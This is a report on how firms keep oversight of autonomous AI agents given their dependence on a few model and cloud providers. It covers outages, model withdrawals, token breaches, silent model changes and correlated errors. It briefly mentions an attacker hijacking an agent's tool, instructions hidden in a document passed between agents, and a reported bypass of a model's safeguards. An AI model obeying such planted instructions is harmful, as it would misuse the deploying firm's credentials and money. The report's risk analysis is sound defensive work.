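# Dependence on a few AI agent platforms, and how enterprises can keep oversight of autonomous agents

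## Enterprise agents and the three ways control over them becomes concentrated

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human input. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and, in a few cases so far, move money. Most companies rent the model from a provider, a company that supplies models or the platforms agents run on, rather than building their own. A handful of providers serve much of the market. A firm that uses agents in its own business, called the deployer, therefore gives up control both by handing some of its authority to software and by leaving outside companies to run that software. Keeping oversight means that responsible people in the firm can still see what the agents do and can step in early enough to make a difference.

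### What an agent consists of

The model at the centre of an agent is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot pay an invoice or delete a file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, uses the term "harness" for the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The study uses "scaffold" for the additional software that gives the model tools, such as a payment system or a mailbox, and often a memory, which stores information the agent can consult later. The agent also needs credentials, the keys or tokens that prove to other systems that it may act.

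Together, these parts run a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. Reid and colleagues use this loop to distinguish agents from other systems. They classify a system without one as a prompt or a fixed workflow, even if its seller calls it an agent.

A chatbot, an automation script and an agent would each handle an invoice with the wrong purchase order number differently. A chatbot can draft a query to the supplier, and a person decides whether to send it. A script detects that two numbers differ and puts the invoice in an error queue, because a programmer wrote that branch. An agent might search the mailbox for the right number, correct the record and pay the invoice, though nobody specified those steps in advance. An engineer can read a script and list everything it could do, but the dependable outer limit on what an agent could do is the set of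 tools and credentials it holds.

An orchestrating agent splits a goal into parts and passes each part to a sub-agent, which reports back. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, notes that some systems create, or "spawn", sub-agents by themselves. Coding products already do this. But by mid-2026, Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, had seen no organisation deliberately link different agents across several business functions. Each sub-agent should normally receive only part of its parent's permissions, and any assessment of what an agent can do has to include the sub-agents it can create.

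### One payment, from instruction to outside effect

A hypothetical insurer has 40 agents and 12 critical workflows, which are processes such as claims handling whose interruption would soon hurt customers or the firm. One agent pays suppliers, working through 1,200 invoices in a daily two-hour run, or ten a minute. The average invoice is £1,500, so the agent pays out £15,000 a minute and £1.8 million a run.

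A single payment passes through several hands, and a different party could halt it at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who could halt it there |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A finance employee sets the goal, to pay the approved invoices due today, and a timer starts the run | The employee, by cancelling the run |
| Preparation | The agent platform gathers the instruction, the invoice data and the agent's memory, and sends them to the model | The platform company, by suspending the agent or the insurer's account |
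| Planning | The model, on servers that a cloud provider rents out, returns a request to pay a named supplier £1,500 | The model provider, by closing the insurer's access; the cloud provider, by cutting off the servers |
| Action | The harness passes the request to the insurer's payment system, with the agent's credential | The insurer as deployer, by withholding approval, blocking the tool or cancelling the credential |
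| Outside effect | The payment system instructs the bank, and the bank pays the supplier | The bank, until the payment becomes final |
| Observation | The harness feeds the confirmation back to the model, and the loop moves on to the next invoice | Any of the parties above, but only for invoices still to come |

A government has no place of its own in this chain. It acts through the others, by ordering one of the companies to stop.

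The halts differ greatly in how much they stop. The employee stops one run. The cloud provider, if it cuts off shared servers, stops every customer on them, and it knows nothing about invoices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of 30 widely used agents, describes the same gap between platform companies, which cannot foresee every use a business will make of an agent, and their customers, which cannot inspect the underlying model. Even a customer with its own stop control may be unable to stop only one agent, since some enterprise platforms document no way to do so without stopping all of them or withdrawing the deployment.

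The number of companies involved also varies. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, so one company fills two rows of the table. A business that builds agents in HubSpot's Breeze, a sales and marketing platform, uses OpenAI's models through HubSpot.

### Authority, dependence and shared dependence

Control over agents can become concentrated inside a single agent, in a firm's relationship with one provider, or across a whole market. A firm can have any one of these problems without the other two.

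Authority is concentrated when one agent holds so many permissions that a single error or intrusion does great damage. The six agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, a company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs show a trusted agent working normally. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a payment agent that can also change suppliers' bank details. Adding a second model provider would not fix this problem, so the firm needs to narrow the agent's permissions and separate the power to change an account number from the power to pay into it.

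A firm's dependence on one provider is a separate problem, which tight permissions do not solve. Suppose that several of the insurer's critical workflows call the same provider's model, and that every agent has only the access it needs. If the provider has an outage or closes the account, those agents all stop anyway. A fallback helps, whether it is another provider, simpler software or people with a written procedure. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, expects them to keep fallback options and to understand their supplier concentration, including reliance on a single model.

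Many firms also depend on the same few providers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, warned that generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure and pre-trained models. Staufer and colleagues point to the same exposure among agents. When nearly all products share a few model families, a price rise, an outage or a decline in a model's safety affects many of them at once. Failures that occur together because they share a cause are called correlated failures. Reid and colleagues describe how these can arise within one company, where many running copies of one agent specification all carry the same flaw. Across a market, the copies run in different companies, and no company can see the others' exposure.

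The insurer cannot solve that last problem alone. It can arrange a second provider, but if its competitors have arranged the same one, an outage at the first sends all of them to the second at the same time. Someone with a view of the whole market has to measure the overlap, and in practice that means supervisors. The FSB acknowledges that third-party dependence is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and suppliers disclose too little.

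The remedies can also conflict. If the insurer moves all 40 agents onto one platform, its security team can check and cancel permissions in one place, but a failure of that platform would stop every agent. Adding a second provider reduces this dependence but creates another set of credentials and connections to guard. The six agencies warn that every added component gives attackers one more way in. A firm that misidentifies its kind of concentration may therefore spend money on a remedy that makes its actual problem slightly worse.

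### How many firms run agents

The best official statistics cover AI in general and do not count agents separately. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. That share counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted share reached 50% to 60%.

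Other estimates are much higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% for December 2025 with an estimate of 78% from a different business survey a month earlier. The 78% is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI in some form, a much looser measure of adoption than the share of firms that have.

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some kind of AI and 18% used large language models. The agents discussed here all run on such models, so at most about 18% of those firms could have had one, though a manager who bought an agent inside another product may not have reported using a language model. *AI Adoption Research*, an earlier survey commissioned by the UK's technology department, covered agents specifically. Interviewers telephoned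 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Among the businesses that had adopted AI, agentic AI was the least used technology, according to Technopolis, one of the two research firms that did the work. The survey is now well over a year old, and the market changes quickly, so this finding may be out of date.

Finance has moved faster, and researchers there have asked about agents directly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey published in April, found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found a higher figure. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of firms in that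 survey had deployed agents, but cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the sector.

Firms that deploy agents rarely give them broad authority. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents to the same survey had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected to have agents that initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. Reid and colleagues found similar caution in Australia, where firms mostly used agents for internal work that someone could check, or limited them to narrow, scripted tasks when they dealt with customers.

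The insurer's payment agent is therefore ahead of ordinary practice in 2026. It also goes beyond the six agencies' advice to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### How concentrated supply is

Many firms already depend on the same suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, and the three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. The model percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms use more than one supplier. A firm that uses two may still be unable to switch between them, and the survey percentages don't show how many firms could.

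The UK survey used a slightly different measure, the share of all reported links between firms and suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers had 79% of cloud links, and the three largest companies that sell access to models had 54% of model links. Two years earlier, the shares were 73% and 44% (Lewis Silkin, 2024). Both shares probably rose, but the size of the rise is less certain because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys.

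Most spending figures come from investors with a stake in the results. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. They work for Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and discloses the investment in the report. a16z, another venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. The two firms disagree about the leader, so at least one is wrong unless they measured different things, which is possible. Neither result suggests a market with many suppliers of similar size.

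Tully and colleagues also judged that only 16% of enterprise deployments were true agents, using a definition close to the loop described above, and that most of the rest were fixed sequences built around a call to a model. The estimate is from November 2025 and measures a share of deployments, while the finance surveys measure shares of firms, but it suggests that some of the agents in those surveys would not meet a strict definition.

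Staufer and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in the result, provide the most direct count for agents as products. Nearly all of the 30 agents in their index, which describes the market at the end of 2025, relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. Nine explicitly let the customer choose among providers, which gives a buyer some freedom to switch. A company that buys agents from three platform companies may still be running all of them on one model family.

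## What happens to customers when a provider fails, withdraws or is breached

A firm that rents its agents can lose control of them through four kinds of supplier event. In an outage, the service stops until engineers repair it. In a withdrawal, the service still works but the firm is no longer allowed to use it. In a breach, an intruder steals access the firm had given the supplier. In a silent change, the service stays up but the model behind it starts to behave differently. The firm will notice an outage within minutes but may not notice a breach or a silent change for weeks.

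### Outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in October 2025 in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as its most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) says it lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. In London time, that was 7:48 am to 10:20 pm on Monday.

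The fault began in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a list of numerical addresses. AWS runs several independent copies of this software so that one can fail without stopping the others. That night, one copy had fallen behind and was still applying an old list when another finished applying a newer one and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The software could not fix the empty record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

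They restored the addresses by 2:25 am, after a little more than two and a half hours, but most of the outage came after that repair. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them, and its attempts to reconnect to them all at once timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. When new servers did start, their network settings arrived late, and a monitoring system took healthy equipment out of service because it appeared to be failing. Servers that had been running before the outage kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until early afternoon.

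AWS does not say how many customers were affected. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop.

Customers who kept a live copy of their data in another region could still use it, although it went out of sync with the Virginia original. Customers without a copy could do very little, and for nearly three hours they could not open a support case. Some customers could not sign in to the console from which they manage their AWS services, and a few kinds of sign-in also failed outside Virginia. Because of a defect in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, customers in every region relied on a Virginia system to check certain credentials. A firm's systems in a second region could therefore still depend partly on Virginia.

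The outage also hit Amazon Connect, a call-centre product. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some call-centre staff could not sign in. If the insurer's backup for its AI claims agents had been a call centre running on Connect in Virginia, it would have lost both.

Model providers have outages of the same kind. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI lost most of its service for more than four hours, including ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI had installed new monitoring software, which flooded the control systems of its server clusters with requests. Engineers found the problem within minutes, but the overload kept them out of the systems they needed to remove the software. A customer has fewer defences against such an outage than against a database failure, because it can copy its own data to another region but can't keep a copy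 of OpenAI's model. It needs a different model that can do the same work.

An agent may also be partway through a job when the service fails. If the insurer's payment run stopped after 40 minutes, the agent would have paid 400 invoices worth £600,000 and left 800 unpaid. Paying those 800 a day late would annoy suppliers. Restarting the run from the beginning could pay the first 400 twice, so the insurer needs a record of completed payments that does not depend on the agent or its provider.

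### Withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, requiring the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method revealed nothing dangerous, but complied with the order.

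The government lifted the order on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension. Anthropic had described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but probably few businesses had started using it in the three days before the suspension.

The effect on customers depended on how they used the model. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian article that draws on the security news site Bleeping Computer, relays Anthropic's notice to developers. New sessions in Anthropic's own products opened on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from customers' software to Fable 5 failed. Someone starting a new chat could therefore use another model, but an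 agent whose code called Fable 5 by name would stop unless its developers had also named an alternative.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to one of them without signing a new contract. Buying Fable 5 through a different cloud company would not have helped. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date for restoring access on Anthropic's own platforms, while for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore it "as quickly as possible".

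Fable 5's users had no warning, whereas users of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had 76 days' notice that they could lose access to OpenAI's models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 August, proposed ending the supply on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and pointed to earlier breaches by other Elon Musk companies. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said it would not supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime.

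The developers who used Cursor were not parties to that contract and had no say in ending it. But IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that they could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. A firm could arrange this in advance, though it would have another bill to pay.

The cut-off never took place. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November, the day of the deadline, without setting a new one. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, which keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds newer ones. A firm that had moved its developers to another tool by November had paid for a move it turned out not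 to need, but a firm that waited could not have counted on an extension that came only on the last day.

The US Defense Department expelled Anthropic as a supplier in a dispute over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department refused to let a supplier restrict lawful military use. On 5 March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo dated the next day gave the armed forces 180 days to remove the company's products.

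The deadline then moved from 27 August, six months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original announcement, to 2 September under the March memo, and then to 29 September under a second memo issued in April (Breaking Defense, 2026). Claude was hard to remove because the armed forces already used it widely. It had been the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

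Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because they measured different things. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that swapping one model for another would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as expecting to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools then used in operations in Iran. The 18-month estimate in Capacity's headline came from users, who may have had their own reasons for wanting to keep Claude. Even so, a firm that allows time only for the technical swap will probably not have enough.

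Military contractors were in a worse position than the department because they did not control the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that some were already cutting ties with Anthropic. Others could have waited for the courts, but the rulings conflicted. A California court struck down one supply-chain-risk designation in August, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the second ruling let the department keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

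Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk of breaching their contracts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Contractors could have kept the agents that did defence work separate from the rest, so that only those agents had to change models.

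### Breach

Customers usually let a supplier's product connect to their other systems by giving the supplier a token, which those systems accept in place of a password. Salesloft, an American sales-software company, held many such tokens, one for each business that connected Drift, its website chatbot, to Salesforce. Through this connection, Drift could send visitors' details to the customer records that the business kept with Salesforce.

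Intruders stole those tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy data from Salesloft customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts, who investigated the theft, said it might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

A token represents a login that someone has already completed, so the intruders did not need any customer's password, and two-step login did not stop them. They also did not have to break into Salesforce itself. They searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that could have opened other systems, because employees and clients sometimes type these into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from it and replaced them all.

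Some customers had a defence. Okta, which sells login software, had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the intruders failed when they tried to use Okta's token from somewhere else. Other customers could have limited which records Drift was able to read, or removed passwords from old support requests. But none of them could have seen the earlier part of the attack, which took place in Salesloft's own systems. Salesloft later disclosed that from March to June, months before they touched any customer's data, intruders had been inside the account where it kept its software code.

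An agent platform may hold the same kind of token for each of its customers, and an agent's token can be more powerful. Drift's tokens let the thieves read records, but the insurer's payment agent holds a credential that can send money. A thief who stole it could use it at any time, not just during the agent's two-hour daily run. Even at the agent's normal pace of £15,000 a minute, the thief could send out £900,000 in an hour unless the payment system or the bank refused the transfers. Permissions inside the agent platform would not stop a thief who went straight to the payment system, so the limits have to be set in the payment system itself.

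### Silent change

Any company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, and the appeals court's reasoning in the Anthropic case touched on this power. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Most customers face a more ordinary version of this problem when a provider changes a model for good reasons and an agent built on it starts to work differently.

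Fable 5 changed in this way when it came back in July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It was meant to stop the bypass that had led to the government's order, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. An agent calling Fable 5 could get some answers from an older model, and the share could differ from what its developers had tested in June.

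Anthropic tells users when this happens, but nobody reads the notices when an agent works overnight. The customer's developers would have to write code that records each notice and alerts a person. The customer could also retest the agent before putting it back to work, but could not turn the classifier off or find out in advance which requests would trigger it.

Model retirement is more predictable. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), which relays OpenAI's published schedule, explains that requests to a retired model return an error and do not pass automatically to a newer one. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working the same day.

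A firm that misses the date will notice the outage, but one that switches in time may have a problem that is harder to notice, because it wrote and tested its instructions for the old model. Some settings have also changed. For example, GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" level of reasoning, but two of the suggested replacements do not. OpenAI's recommended substitute for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per unit of input text, so a firm may be tempted to choose a cheaper model that it has tested less.

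Small differences between models add up when an agent processes 1,200 invoices a day. Suppose the insurer's old model always held back invoices with no matching purchase order, but its replacement pays some of them, amounting to 1% of all invoices. That makes 12 wrong payments a day, worth £18,000. The service would be up and every payment would look normal in the log. After ten runs the insurer would have wrongly paid out £180,000, and it might find out only when someone reconciled the accounts.

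To catch this, the insurer could keep a few hundred past invoices with known correct outcomes and run them through the agent before every model change and regularly between changes. It could also ask for a dated version of a model, which should protect it from updates released under the same general name. This protection ends when the provider retires the model, since OpenAI's shutdown covers the dated versions too.

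### Whether large providers are still the safer choice

InfoQ reported that after the October outage, engineers debated whether to spread their systems across several AWS regions or leave the public cloud altogether. The usual argument against leaving is that a large provider is more reliable and secure than anything most firms could run themselves, so a firm that leaves will have more failures, though they will get less publicity.

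The reply is probably right about outages for most firms. Fourteen and a half hours is about 0.17% of a year, so if Northern Virginia had no other failure in those twelve months, it was available more than 99.8% of the time. A firm's own servers would have to do better than that to be more reliable. AWS's engineers identified the fault within 50 minutes, at around midnight. Few insurers with a small technical team could do the same, especially if the one person who understood the system was away.

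People make this argument more confidently than the evidence supports, though. AWS publishes a summary when an incident has broad and significant effects on its customers, and keeps it online for at least five years. Most firms publish nothing comparable about their own server rooms, so outsiders can't compare the two records. Total downtime is also an incomplete measure. Fifteen one-hour failures would add up to slightly more than the AWS outage, but the insurer could fit its two-hour payment run around each of them. It would lose the whole working day to a single failure that lasted from breakfast until late evening, and many other firms could lose the same day.

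The reply is only partly right about security. A large provider can afford specialists whom a mid-sized insurer can't, and in August 2025 Salesforce's own defences held. Its customers still lost data because they had connected a smaller supplier to it, and moving to a stronger provider would not have prevented this. They needed to know which other companies held tokens to their accounts and what those tokens could do.

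Good engineering does not prevent a withdrawal. Fable 5 was working when Anthropic switched it off, and Claude was working when the Pentagon ordered its removal. The largest providers may face a greater risk of withdrawal than small ones because governments and competitors pay more attention to them, but three cases from one year are too few to establish that.

A firm that wants protection against a provider withdrawing a model or changing it without notice can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. No provider can switch off or alter the copy on the firm's own servers. But the firm must then itself find faults, install security fixes and keep the machines running, and many firms rented their models to avoid that work.

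## How shared providers can make many firms fail together

The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted thousands of sites on the same day, and the Salesloft thieves may have taken data from more than 700 organisations. Each customer could treat the event as a problem with a supplier, but a financial supervisor, or an insurer that covered many of those customers, would have to add up the losses.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a large part of a sector or economy, or hits it all at once. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four signs of it: wide reach, collective harm greater than the sum of individual losses, harm that may be irreversible, and knock-on effects that are hard to predict. A failure that stops 60 banks from making payments on the same day might show all four signs, while one that makes 60 firms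 pay their suppliers a day late would have wide reach but probably none of the others.

### Three routes from one fault to many firms

The simplest way for many firms to fail together is for a component they share, such as a cloud region or a model provider, to stop working. Their agents stop too, and everyone notices at once.

Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistake while they appear to work normally. Suppose 60 insurers run the payment agent described earlier, and all of them switch to the replacement model that wrongly pays out £18,000 a day at each company. Together they would lose £1.08 million a day, and each finance team would probably look for a cause inside its own company.

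Errors can also pass between firms whose agents deal with each other. For example, a garage's agent might send an insurer's claims agent an estimate with the wrong price for a part. The claims agent accepts it and passes the total to a reinsurer's agent, which then sets aside the wrong amount of money. An attacker could use the same path by hiding instructions in the estimate. The error could spread even if all three firms used different providers, so diversifying providers would not necessarily stop it.

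### How much a shared provider changes the odds

Suppose 100 firms each have an agent failure in 1% of months, or about once every eight years. If the failures are independent, an average of one firm has a failure each month. The chance that ten or more firms have one in a given month is about 8 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 60 of the firms, including the insurer, share a provider that causes half of their failures. The provider fails in 0.5% of months, and each failure stops all 60 firms. The chance that ten or more firms fail together is at least 1 in 200, about 65,000 times higher than before. Yet each firm still fails in 1% of months, so the insurer could not detect the difference from its own records.

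| How the 100 firms are supplied | Chance that ten or more fail in a month | Roughly how often | Chance that 60 or more fail in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 8 in 100 million | Once in a million years | Practically zero |
| 60 firms share one provider | At least 1 in 200 | Once in 17 years | At least 1 in 200 |
| The 60 firms use three providers, 20 each | At least 1 in 67 | Once in 6 years | About 1 in 8 million |

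The last row assumes that each of the three providers fails in 0.5% of months, independently of the others. Spreading the firms out makes group failures about three times as frequent, because three companies can now cause one. But a typical failure stops 20 firms, and the other 80 can carry on. This is an improvement if the economy copes better with frequent small failures than with rare large ones. For payments or hospital care, most people would probably prefer the small ones.

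The same figures show why insurance companies worry about shared providers. Suppose an underwriter sells each of the 100 firms £1 million of cover, and every failure leads to a full claim. Its claims average £1 million a month in every row, but in the second row it needs at least £60 million for the month in which the provider fails.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Ordinary software has already made many firms fail at once, and the losses have been measured. CrowdStrike, an American security company, regularly sends its customers' computers small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a file that made its software look for a 21st input when it had only 20. The software runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine.

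CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many machines that had received it crashed again at every restart, and technicians often had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were far larger than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of those losses.

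Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software so that others would encounter any new defects first. This did not protect them, because the version setting applied to the software but not to the small files. Similarly, if a firm requests a dated version of a model, other parts of the service, such as a safety classifier, may still change for everyone on the same day.

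### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

The three-provider row in the table depends on the providers failing independently. Their outages may be nearly independent, unless they rent servers from the same cloud company, but their mistakes are much less likely to be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models answering 12,032 questions on another public leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

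Using a different company's model made surprisingly little difference. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points in the set of 71 and 7 points in the set of 349. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. A second good model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its separate brand suggests, though shared mistakes are not necessarily becoming more common, because accurate models make fewer mistakes overall.

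Models sold under different brands can also be more closely connected than they appear. One Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

However, comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two unconnected models could choose the same one. Models can also favour particular answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern beyond overall skill across 24 models, though it came mainly from one small model.

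Later studies address some of these objections. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for each model's preference for certain answer letters and still found that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models chose the same wrong option in 67% to 71% of shared errors, against an expected 31% to 38%. That result rests on only 14 or 15 shared errors per pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also accounts for tempting wrong options, using a baseline that estimates how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. A firm choosing a backup model could make the same comparison on its own past cases.

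Studies that don't use multiple-choice questions also find strong correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. In earlier research, human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, which would push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

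*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors correlated at 0.91 when the same model answered twice and 0.59 when two different models answered. If the errors in each pair of estimates have a correlation of *r*, then *N* estimates are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates, and 30 from a single model to about 1.1. Using different models helps, but far less than one would expect from the number of models.

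None of this research measured agents at work. An agent that pays invoices can look things up and use tools, which may correct some errors or add new ones that the models do not share. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that two providers' models fail independently, but the insurer cannot use it to estimate how often two payment agents would wrongly pay the same invoice.

### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

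Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can make firms collectively worse off even if nothing breaks and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative.

In one hiring model, two firms choose from the same applicants. Each can use its own human assessor or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. One firm picks first and takes its top-ranked applicant. If the second firm uses the same ranking, it hires the next person on the list, even if the algorithm overrated them. If it has its own assessor, it judges everyone left afresh and may spot a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the assessors, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but the two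 firms would hire better people between them if both used assessors.

Kim and colleagues tested this theory in a simulated job market with real CVs and 20 language models. As the theory predicts, among the markets that used language models, the best applicants were least likely to be hired when every firm used the same model. But firms did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. A firm should therefore not choose a much worse model just to avoid the one its competitors use.

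The results for applicants show how monoculture could affect customers. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all 20 had used the same ranking, 75% would have received none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But if insurers' agents made similar decisions about whom to cover, a person wrongly refused by one might be refused by most of the others.

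### A mathematical model of many agents on one foundation model

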